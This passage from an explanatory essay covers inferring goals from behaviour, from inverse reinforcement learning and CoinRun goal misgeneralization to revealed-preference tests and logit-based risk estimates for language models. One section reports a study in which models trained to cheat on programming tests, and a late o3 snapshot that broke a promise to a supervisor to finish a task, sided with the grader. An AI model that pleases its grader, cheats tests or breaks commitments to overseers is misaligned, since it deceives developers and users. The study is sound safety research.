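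More data from the same environment doesn't settle which goal the agent has. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour identifies rewards only up to shaping, however much of it is recorded. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward for events that never occur is also unconstrained. In CoinRun, for example, the agent never met a coin in the middle of a level during training, so its choices couldn't show what such a coin was worth to it.

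Rawat and Rust also describe a reward that fits any behaviour perfectly if choices follow the Bradley-Terry noise model. The reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. An agent that goes right 90% of the time and left 10% gets −0.105 for going right and −2.303 for going left. These rewards reproduce the 90:10 split whatever the agent's goal was, because they only restate how often it chose each action.

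Economists usually get a single answer by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because a wrong assumption gives wrong rewards that still fit the choices perfectly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead lets the reward vary over time and assumes it changes only rarely or combines a few features. These assumptions can be reasonable, but they wouldn't have helped with CoinRun, where both candidate rewards stay fixed and each depends on a single feature of the level.

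The method can still be useful. Rawat and Rust report that a model fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of route recommendations by 16–24%. Drivers' rewards may be ambiguous in principle, but that matters less when the roads stay much the same.

### Separating goals from errors

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from some random noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias and blind spot. An observer who knows the agent's whole policy then has to split it into a reward and a planner.

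Their first theorem is that any reward fits any policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. They then single out three explanations that fit every agent. For an agent that always moves right, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward for moving right | Reward for any other move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Moves right |
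| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Moves right |
| Follows the rule "move right" | 0 | 0 | Moves right |

The first agent is a perfect maximizer of $R$, the second is a perfect minimizer of $-R$, and the third has no goal. For a more complicated agent, the reward in the first row is 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for any other action.

Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. A planner and a reward together generate the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table needs only a few more lines than the policy, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Searching for the shortest one therefore gives no reason to prefer the pair that people would call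 correct. Even if the search found that pair, putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward would give another pair of nearly the same length, with the same behaviour and the opposite goal.

One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the correct answer is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which is fair but doesn't prove the point. They also only conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They reason that a full account of human bias contains a lot of detail that behaviour doesn't settle, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. This is less convincing for a small game-playing program, whose errors may be easy to describe, but the minus-sign argument applies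 to the program as well as to people.

Choosing between two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation does not improve prediction. The choice matters to anyone who wants to act on the reward, for instance by building an assistant that pursues it on the agent's behalf. An assistant given the reward with the wrong sign would work against the agent it was meant to help.

### Changing the environment and assuming something about errors

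If the agent is a competent maximizer, an observer can distinguish between the goals that fit its choices by changing its environment, much as an economist would change prices. Moving the coin did this for CoinRun. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that such an agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant. In the example above, observing the agent once after the rebuilding would show which column was right.

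Each change tests only the question it was designed for. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour affected its choices more than shape did, but the test doesn't show whether other features shared by the yellow line and the gem also had an effect.

Varying the environment during training, by contrast, can change the goal that the agent acquires. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. A maze agent's goal was harder to change. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then spread the cheese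 over a growing region around the corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Training may therefore not remove a goal even when that goal is no longer the best explanation of the reward.

A maximizer of $R$ and a minimizer of $-R$ act alike in every environment, so changing the environment can't separate them. Changing it also doesn't settle how to interpret an agent stuck against a wall with a coin behind it. The agent may want to go right and be good at it, or it may want the coin but fail to recognize coins that aren't at the end. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring in what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as an error, and that no amount of observation can supply these.

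Researchers routinely make such assumptions. Random utility models, including those used to fit utilities to language models, assume that noise never makes the worse option the more likely choice, which excludes the minimizer. Langosco and colleagues make a similar assumption in a small grid world, where a goal is a square to reach and errors are random missteps. They then compare how probable a given path is for an agent with such a goal and for a simple rule without one. A path to the target's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while mostly random wandering had a probability of 0.07. The blind-spot explanation does badly on this test because a blind spot causes the same error every time. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in environments larger than a grid.

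Armstrong and colleagues got their extra information from a person. Their program used 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, to produce two candidate goals that corresponded to going right and getting the coin. A person then picked one, which supplied information that 100,000 training levels could not. After further training on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

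### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

Language models now raise a more serious version of the CoinRun problem. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their answers. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that tries to get high scores from the grader makes the same choices as one that tries to serve people. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these two goals apart, as moving the coin does in CoinRun. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

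The researchers fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented the disagreement between the grader and the users as fact. They did not state the disagreement in the prompt because a capable model might recognize this as a test or not believe it. The documents described what each party prefers but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy. Most of the preferences concerned trivial points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

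In early trials the documents described only one party, and this didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted it. So the final design always sets two parties against each other, and uses two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite, and the second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often they produce $f$:

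$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A general preference for single quotation marks raises both rates, so it largely cancels out in the gap between them. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first tried this on three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to its weak training. For a more independent check, they used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favour from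 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

They then measured four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The most striking result came from a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the job only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse, a gap of 78 points. For an early snapshot the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

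This is good evidence that the late snapshot's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader, at least in this kind of task. But it comes from a single training run, and the problem of separating goals from errors remains. Models didn't always recall the documents while working on a task, so a small gap may mean that a model is indifferent to the grader or that it failed to remember what the grader rewards. A large gap could mean that a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, or that it seeks approval so that further training won't change some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both motives lead to the same choices as long as the grader is evaluating the model.

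## Language models spending a budget

Researchers can test a language model's choices as they would a shopper's by describing prices and a budget in a prompt. Chen and colleagues published the first such study in 2023, and GPT-3.5 came close to a perfect score. The model is now several generations old, but the study is still worth examining in detail because later researchers reused its tasks and because its figures suggest that GPT-3.5 got its score largely by doing simple arithmetic on the numbers in the prompt.

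### Twenty-five rounds with 100 points

The prompt told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker and pick the solutions it liked most. In each of 25 rounds, it divided 100 points between two goods. The prompt stated how much of each good one point would buy, for example 0.8 kg of meat or 0.2 kg of tomatoes, so the price of a good was 1 divided by its rate. The researchers drew the rates at random between 0.1 and 1, with at least one rate in each round at 0.5 or higher. They repeated the 25 rounds 100 times for each of four pairs of goods, which made 10,000 choices in all:

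- Risk: two assets, only one of which would pay out, with a 50% chance for each.
- Time: money today and money in a month.
- Giving: money for the decision maker and money for a stranger.
- Food: meat and tomatoes.

For comparison, 347 adults from a representative US sample did the same tasks. About a third got the main wording, and the rest got one of two variations. Each adult earned $6, and one in 30 also received a bonus, which usually depended on one of their decisions. The food choices were hypothetical for the adults too.

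| Domain | GPT-3.5, average CCEI | GPT-3.5, runs without violations | Adults, average CCEI | Adults without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 95% | 0.980 | 61% |
| Time | 0.997 | 89% | 0.985 | 79% |
| Giving | 0.997 | 81% | 0.967 | 52% |
| Food | 0.999 | 92% | 0.963 | 43% |

Simulated agents that chose at random on the same kind of budgets averaged about 0.72, and 99.9% of them violated GARP, so the test had very high power.

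Children's average CCEI scores are close to adults'. In their experiment with crisps and juice, Harbaugh and colleagues found averages of 0.93 among seven-year-olds, 0.96 among eleven-year-olds and 0.94 among university students. The shares of participants without violations were 26%, 62% and 65%, respectively. Random choosers scored lower on that experiment's menus than on the language models' budgets, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

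### Rewording the question

As mentioned earlier, GPT-3.5 became less consistent when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point. Chen and colleagues also tried listing 11 bundles from the budget line and asking for the best one. Both variations lowered GPT-3.5's average CCEI in every domain:

| Domain | Units per point (main test) | Points per unit | List of 11 bundles |
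|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Giving | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The score of 0.698 for giving is no better than random choice. The adults' scores also fell in some domains, but by less. The list of 11 bundles most closely matches the menus that Harbaugh and colleagues gave to children. In that format, GPT-3.5's score for food was well below the seven-year-olds' 0.93.

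Other changes made little difference. At a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid answer 9.8% of the time, but its valid answers were about as consistent as before. Telling it to act as a woman, a young child or an elderly person had no significant effect either.

### The same preferences for meat, money and strangers

Chen and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the choices, leaving out any run or person with a CCEI below 0.95. For the values they found, it ranks bundles by

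$$\alpha\, x_1^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, x_2^{\rho}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the first good, which is money today, money for oneself or meat, depending on the task. In the risk task, it is the weight on the better outcome. The parameter $\rho$ measures how willing the agent is to give up an even mix for a larger total. When $\rho$ is 1 and the weights are equal, the agent spends everything on the cheaper good.

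| Domain | $\alpha$, GPT-3.5 | $\alpha$, adults | $\rho$, GPT-3.5 | $\rho$, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Giving | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

The adults' parameters differ a good deal between domains. They cared more about their own money than a stranger's, and they put nearly everything on whichever date paid better. GPT-3.5's parameters are all close to 0.5. If both are exactly 0.5 and the prompt gives rates of $M$ and $N$, the best choice is to put this share of the points on the first good:

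$$\frac{M}{M+N}$$

With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, that means 80 points on the first good and 20 on the second. A program that read only the two rates, ignoring whether they concerned meat or a stranger's income, would therefore produce almost the same parameters as GPT-3.5 in all four domains. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as more patient and more concerned for others than the adults were, but their estimates are equally consistent with it simply dividing the points according to the rates.

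One of their checks on the test's power also suggests that GPT-3.5 followed a single rule. They built artificial choosers by drawing each of the 25 choices at random from those made by either human participants or GPT-3.5. At least 95% of the choosers built from people's choices violated GARP, because different people want different things. Only 8% to 26% of those built from GPT-3.5's choices did.

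The fitted function may not carry over to other questions about the same goods. In a sample answer in the study's appendix, GPT-3.5 preferred 40 kg of meat with 10 kg of tomatoes to 72 kg of meat with 2 kg of tomatoes, because the first was more balanced. The fitted function for food gives the opposite ranking. With both parameters at 0.5, it ranks bundles by the sum of the square roots of their quantities, which is $\sqrt{40}+\sqrt{10}$, about 9.5, for the first and $\sqrt{72}+\sqrt{2}$, about 9.9, for the second. In another sample answer, GPT-3.5 put 70 points on meat partly because meat was "more expensive", although a point bought four times as much meat as tomatoes. These are single answers, but they are a reason to test fitted preferences on new kinds of questions before relying on them.

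### Simple rules that always pass

An agent can get a perfect consistency score while ignoring prices. Suppose it always splits a 100-point budget equally between two goods. At rates of 1 and 0.5 units per point it gets (50,25), and at rates of 0.4 and 0.6 it gets (20,30). In the first round, (20,30) would have cost only 80 points, so the agent reveals a preference for (50,25). In the second round, (50,25) would have cost about 167 points, which is over budget, so choosing (20,30) does not contradict that preference.

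The same holds for any set of rates. In a round with rates $M$ and $N$, the bundle that the agent buys at rates $M'$ and $N'$ would cost

$$50\left(\frac{M'}{M} + \frac{N'}{N}\right)$$

points. If the agent can afford it, the two ratios average at most 1, so their product is also at most 1. Multiplying the two quantities in a bundle therefore gives a number no larger for the rejected bundle than for the chosen one, and a strictly smaller number if the rejected bundle cost less than 100 points. Each strict step in a chain of revealed preferences lowers this number and no step raises it, so the chain can't form a forbidden loop. The agent's CCEI is 1 after 25 rounds, and would still be 1 after 25,000.

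Several other rules also pass every time, because each one happens to maximize a utility function. This is what they do at rates of 0.8 and 0.2:

| Rule | Points | Quantities | Utility function that it maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the points equally | 50 and 50 | 40 and 10 | $x_1 x_2$ |
| Split the points in proportion to the rates | 80 and 20 | 64 and 4 | $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$ |
| Spend everything on the cheaper good | 100 and 0 | 80 and 0 | $x_1+x_2$ |
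| Buy equal quantities | 20 and 80 | 16 and 16 | $\min(x_1,x_2)$ |

Chen and colleagues did check that GPT-3.5 responded to prices. When a good became relatively more expensive, GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of it, with rank correlations between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for the adults. But an agent that always spends 50 points on each good gets a correlation of −1, since 50 points buy less of a good when its price rises.

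High test power does not solve this problem, because an agent with a fixed rule does not choose at random. Adding goods and rounds makes the test harder for people to pass. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) applied the test to an experiment in which 154 people divided a budget among three goods 50 times, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP. An agent that always spent a third of its budget on each good would also have passed.

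Rewording the question can reveal that an agent follows a fixed rule, provided that the tester compares the choices themselves. Suppose an agent always splits 100 points between two goods in proportion to the numbers in the prompt. If the prompt gives rates of 0.8 and 0.2 units per point, the agent puts 80 points on the first good and buys 64 units of it and 4 of the second. If the prompt gives the same rates as 1.25 and 5 points per unit, the agent puts 20 points on the first good and buys 16 units of each. Its CCEI is 1 under either wording, so comparing only those scores would not reveal the rule.

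GPT-3.5's score fell when the wording changed, so it didn't simply apply one of these rules to the new numbers. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 tended to fall back on a 50–50 split, a common phrase in texts about sharing. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always split its points equally would have kept a perfect score. Switching between rules from round to round could have produced the violations.

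### Later models and assigned roles

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and giving tasks on four newer models, two large and two small. Each model again completed 100 runs of 25 rounds.

| Model | Risk | Giving | Risk, from a list | Giving, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
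| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.902 | 0.916 |

Choosing from a list, here of 21 options, no longer lowered the large models' scores, but it still lowered those of the small ones. Putting all 25 rounds into one prompt had a similar effect, lowering Qwen's score for risk from 0.980 to 0.739 while the large models stayed at 0.999 or above. Wang and colleagues reviewed seven features of such experiments, but not the wording of prices, so their results don't show whether newer models are still affected by the change that most lowered GPT-3.5's score for giving.

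They also assigned the models 14 roles that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None had a significant effect on any model's CCEI, but the same roles often changed what the models chose in other economic games, such as dividing money with another player. A role can therefore change a model's choices without making them less consistent.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reported a very different result for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its average CCEI was 0.127 in the role of a biotechnology expert and 0.298 in the role of an economist. Without an expert role, the average was 0.916 in one set of runs and 0.850 in another.

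An average of 0.127 is far below what random choice would normally produce. Two bad rounds can lower a score that much. Suppose an agent spends everything on the second good at rates of 1 and 0.1, and everything on the first good when the rates are swapped. It gets 10 units each time. In each round, it could have bought the other round's bundle for a tenth of its budget, so its CCEI is 0.1. The low average might come from a role that made the model disregard prices, or from an error in recording or scoring the answers.

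Wen's other figures should also be read with caution. The agent without an expert role had 99 GARP violations in 100 runs, so the baseline was itself inconsistent. Wen's table lists a CCEI of 0.873 for the GPT model that Chen and colleagues tested, although the model's scores in their main test were 0.997 or higher. One column is described as the correlation between each agent's choices and those of humans, yet it lists −0.75 for the humans themselves. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested more roles and models between them, and their results suggest that an ordinary role does not make choices less consistent. Wen's expert roles included instructions about professional priorities, which might matter more than the role itself.

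### Scoring and training without labelled answers

Most tests of language models need an answer key. A GARP test doesn't, because it compares a model's answers only with each other. Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using this property both to evaluate models and to train them. The tester generates budget problems, collects the model's choices and computes the penalty

$$1 - \text{CCEI}$$

A developer can report this number as a score or add it to the training loss. The problems might concern groceries, retirement savings or the use of time. Andrews also suggests describing the same budget in several ways and pooling the answers, which penalizes a model whose choices depend on the wording. A second model could search for budgets likely to expose contradictions. Since Afriat's theorem holds in both directions, once a set of choices satisfies GARP, no other test of the same choices can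 show that they are inconsistent with maximizing utility.

One weakness of the penalty is that the CCEI can be 1 even when GARP fails, as in the earlier example where a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. The money pump index detects that violation, but it would jump to 0 if the agent's second purchase were even slightly larger. Andrews prefers a penalty that changes gradually with the model's choices.

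Random prices prevent such false perfect scores, as mentioned earlier. Andrews's lemma sets out the exact conditions:

1. The tester draws each round's prices independently from a continuous distribution.
2. The budget is fixed, or the tester draws it independently of the prices.
3. Each choice depends only on the prices and budget in its own round.
4. The agent always spends its whole budget.

When prices are drawn from a continuous distribution, a bundle chosen in one round has zero probability of costing exactly another round's budget, because the prices would have to satisfy one particular equation. If GARP fails, then every step in the loop of preferences that violates it is therefore strict with probability one. The loop remains when all the budgets shrink slightly, so the CCEI is below 1.

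The existing tests don't quite meet these conditions. Chen and colleagues rounded their rates to two decimals. Like Wang and colleagues, they also asked all 25 questions in one conversation, where earlier rounds can influence later choices. Exact ties should still be rare, but a tester who wants the guarantee needs finely graded prices and a new conversation for each round.

Training on this penalty could also teach a model one of the simple rules from the table above. A model that learned to spend the same amount on every good would have a penalty of zero, whatever the goods were. Andrews accepts more generally that a coherent model's beliefs and aims "could be terrible". A model that consistently chose whatever did the most harm could also avoid the penalty, so developers would still need other ways to judge and train models.

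Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty might disturb training in unexpected ways and that developers would have to decide how much weight to give it. They also cite research on people by Nitsch and colleagues (2022), which found that the CCEI depends heavily on how the experimenter designs the test.

Andrews describes two companion tests. One is for probabilities and uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of stated probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can combine bets against them into a guaranteed profit. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone who sells the model both bets at those prices, with a stake of 0.5 on each, collects 0.55 and pays out 0.5 whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, here 0.05. Andrews cites a study by Paleka and colleagues (2025) which found that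 the consistency of models' forecasts predicts their accuracy, so developers can learn something about a model's performance even without an answer key.

The other test, for choice under uncertainty, comes from a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015). It asks whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function for money can explain all of an agent's investments, assuming the agent doesn't seek risk for its own sake. An agent might buy 6 units of an asset that pays out if it rains and 3.4 units of one that pays out if it doesn't, even though the rain asset costs 10% more. That makes sense only if it considers rain more likely than not. With a larger budget and equal prices, it might then buy 14 units of the rain asset and 16 of the other, which makes sense only if it considers rain no more likely than dry weather. The agent couldn't afford the second bundle when it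 chose the first, so it satisfies GARP, but it fails the stricter test. Andrews found no study that had applied such tests to language models.

### Training a forecaster on consistent choices

GARP can also help a model predict what other people will buy, whether or not the model has consistent preferences of its own. Aguiar and Kashaev fine-tuned Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, on the purchases of 50,000 simulated buyers. A program drew each buyer's purchases at random and kept only those that didn't violate GARP when combined with the buyer's earlier purchases.

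They then tested the model on the 154 people from the three-good experiment. Given each person's first 35 choices and the prices for the following rounds, it predicted what the person would buy. Fine-tuning reduced the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Over 10 choices, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for the other 33. The gain is useful, especially since most of these people violated GARP themselves.

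It is less clear that GARP was responsible for the model's accuracy. The simulated buyers also spent exactly 100 in every round, so much of the accuracy may have come from learning how a fixed budget links prices to quantities. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the fine-tuned model with the original Chronos-2 and with random guesses. A version fine-tuned on buyers who spent the same budget but could violate GARP would have shown how much consistency with GARP contributed.

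## Language models choosing between investments

A budget test can show that a language model's choices are consistent, but not how strongly the model prefers one option to another. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are published, researchers can examine this more directly by reading the scores from which the model draws each answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses these scores to estimate how twelve models trade off return against risk when choosing investments. Buchanan and Foster then trained one of the models to have a risk attitude they had chosen in advance.

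### Treating a model's scores as utilities

Engineers call a token's score its logit. In symbols, the sampling rule described earlier gives token $i$, with logit $u_i$ at temperature $\tau$, the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of answers. Economists call it the conditional logit, which Daniel McFadden set out in 1972. In McFadden's model, the chooser adds a random shock to each option's utility and takes the option with the highest total:

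$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

The shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a draw below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. To see that the two formulas agree, suppose option $i$ receives the shock $\varepsilon$. A rival $j$ loses to it if $j$'s shock is below $\varepsilon + (u_i-u_j)/\tau$. Since the shocks are independent, the probability that every rival loses is the product of the separate probabilities. Averaging that product over all values of $\varepsilon$, with $t = e^{-\varepsilon}$, gives

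$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}$$

which is the first formula again. So the logits play the part of the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. An economist studying people has to infer the utilities from choices, after assuming something about the noise. With an open-weight model, the researcher can read them off, and the only noise is the program's random draw.

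This match doesn't show that the scores measure preferences, because the proof allows each prompt to have its own logits. An investment's utility could therefore change when it moves from first to second place in the list, or when the alternatives change.

The match also requires a one-token answer. If the model first writes out some reasoning $r$, its probability of answering A is an average over everything it might have written:

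$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

An average of conditional logits is usually not a conditional logit, in which case no single pair of scores represents the two options. Buchanan and Foster therefore told the models to reply with only one letter.

### Twelve models and 170 portfolios

The study took place in June 2026 and covered seven open-weight models and five proprietary ones. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (how far the actual return tends to stray from the expected one) between 10% and 55%, which made 170 combinations. The researchers offered each model two of these combinations for an "annual financial portfolio" and asked which it preferred. For the proprietary models, whose logits are hidden, they mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers.

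They scored the models from 0 to 1 on six properties:

- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the listed letters.
- Reflexivity is 1 if the model gives A and B equal probabilities when both describe the same portfolio, and 0 if it always picks the same letter.
- Monotonicity is the share of pairs in which the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk than the other.
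- Transitivity is the share of cases in which a model that favours a over b and b over c also favours a over c.
- Continuity is the share of cases in which the model passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes from worse than a reference portfolio to better.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives is 1 if the odds between two portfolios stay the same when the menu gains a third that is worse than both.

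| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | Scale $\kappa$ | Risk aversion $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
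| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

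The table leaves out monotonicity and continuity because every model scored 1.000 on both. Continuity is hard to fail, since the test uses only paths with one end that the model ranks above the reference portfolio and one that it ranks below. Monotonicity and transitivity are more informative, because random preferences would score about 0.5 on each. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity, at 0.857. Its score comes from 25 answers per question, so chance could account for some of its cycles between nearly equal portfolios. A simple rule, such as always taking the higher expected return, would also score 1.000 on monotonicity and transitivity.

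Completeness was at least 0.9 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than A and B. The completeness index measures only whether a model answers A or B. An agent with no preference between two portfolios could still pick a letter every time, so a forced choice can't establish completeness in the economist's sense.

### Position bias

Three models scored 0.000 on reflexivity, which means they almost always chose the same letter when the two portfolios were identical. This is harmless in itself, because either choice gives the same portfolio. But the same bias can affect choices between different portfolios, so Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, with the portfolios in opposite orders.

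Suppose a model favors portfolio X over Y by 2 logits and favors whichever is listed first by 3. If the first option is labeled A and the second B, A's logit exceeds B's by 2 + 3 = 5 when X comes first and by −2 + 3 = 1 when Y comes first. Half the difference between these gaps is the preference, 2, and half their sum is the position bias, 3. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes the same correction for longer lists, which places every option in every position once and averages the logarithms of its probabilities. This removes the bias exactly if each logit is the sum of one number for the option and one for the position, which is only approximately true of real models. Averaging the probabilities instead would not remove it exactly.

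The correction shows which portfolio the model would favour without the bias, but the bias still affects its choices. In the example, the model usually picks whichever portfolio comes first, even though the corrected scores show a preference for X. The corrected scores can therefore be perfectly transitive while the model's actual choices depend on the order of the list.

Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical, but their appendix contradicts this. Across the seven open-weight models, position decided none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk. But it decided 14% of choices in which one portfolio had a higher return and the other had lower risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios with about equal fitted utility. People who delegate investment decisions are more likely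 to need help with the last two kinds of choice than with the first.

Newer models still break ties by position. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), Foster tested GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with reasoning on, in a two-player game. In one version, both actions had the same average payoff against an opponent who chose each option equally often, and each model took the first-listed action in at least 348 of 360 answers. When Foster quadrupled the highest payoff for one action, the models took that action at least 95% of the time, wherever it was listed.

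### Estimating attitudes to risk

To turn logits into an attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a return of $x$ has the utility $x - \beta x^2$. A portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ then has the expected utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

An agent with $\beta = 0$ cares only about the expected return. The agent is risk-averse if $\beta$ is positive and risk-seeking if it is negative. The scale $\kappa$ converts utility into logits, so the corrected lead of A over B should be $\kappa(V_A - V_B)$. For each open-weight model, the researchers fitted $\kappa$ and $\beta$ to the leads in 680 pairs of portfolios.

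Their sample question offers a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation, or a 12% return with a 20% standard deviation. With $\beta$ at 0.005, the utilities are:

| Return | Standard deviation | $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100 + 25 = 125 | 5 − 0.625 = 4.375 |
| 12 | 20 | 400 + 144 = 544 | 12 − 2.72 = 9.28 |

The gap is 4.905. Multiplying it by 0.284, the scale estimated for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, gives 1.39 logits. At a temperature of 1, the model should therefore choose the riskier portfolio with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.39})$, or about 80% of the time. The preference would reverse only if $\beta$ exceeded $7/419$, or about 0.0167, which is higher than the estimate for any of the twelve models.

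How often a model picks the riskier portfolio depends on $\kappa$ as well as $\beta$. The fitted values imply that Gemma 4 would pick it almost every time and Llama 3.1 8B only 53% of the time, although both prefer it. To separate models by their attitude to risk, the tester needs to offer portfolios that are closer in appeal. For example, if the riskier portfolio offered a 10% return with a standard deviation of 25%, the preference would reverse at a $\beta$ of 0.0083. Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 8B would then favour the safer portfolio, and the other ten models the riskier one.

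All twelve estimates of $\beta$ were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. For the open-weight models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps on menus that the researchers had selected to make estimation efficient. On randomly drawn menus, it explained 48% to 71%, though the estimates of $\beta$ changed little.

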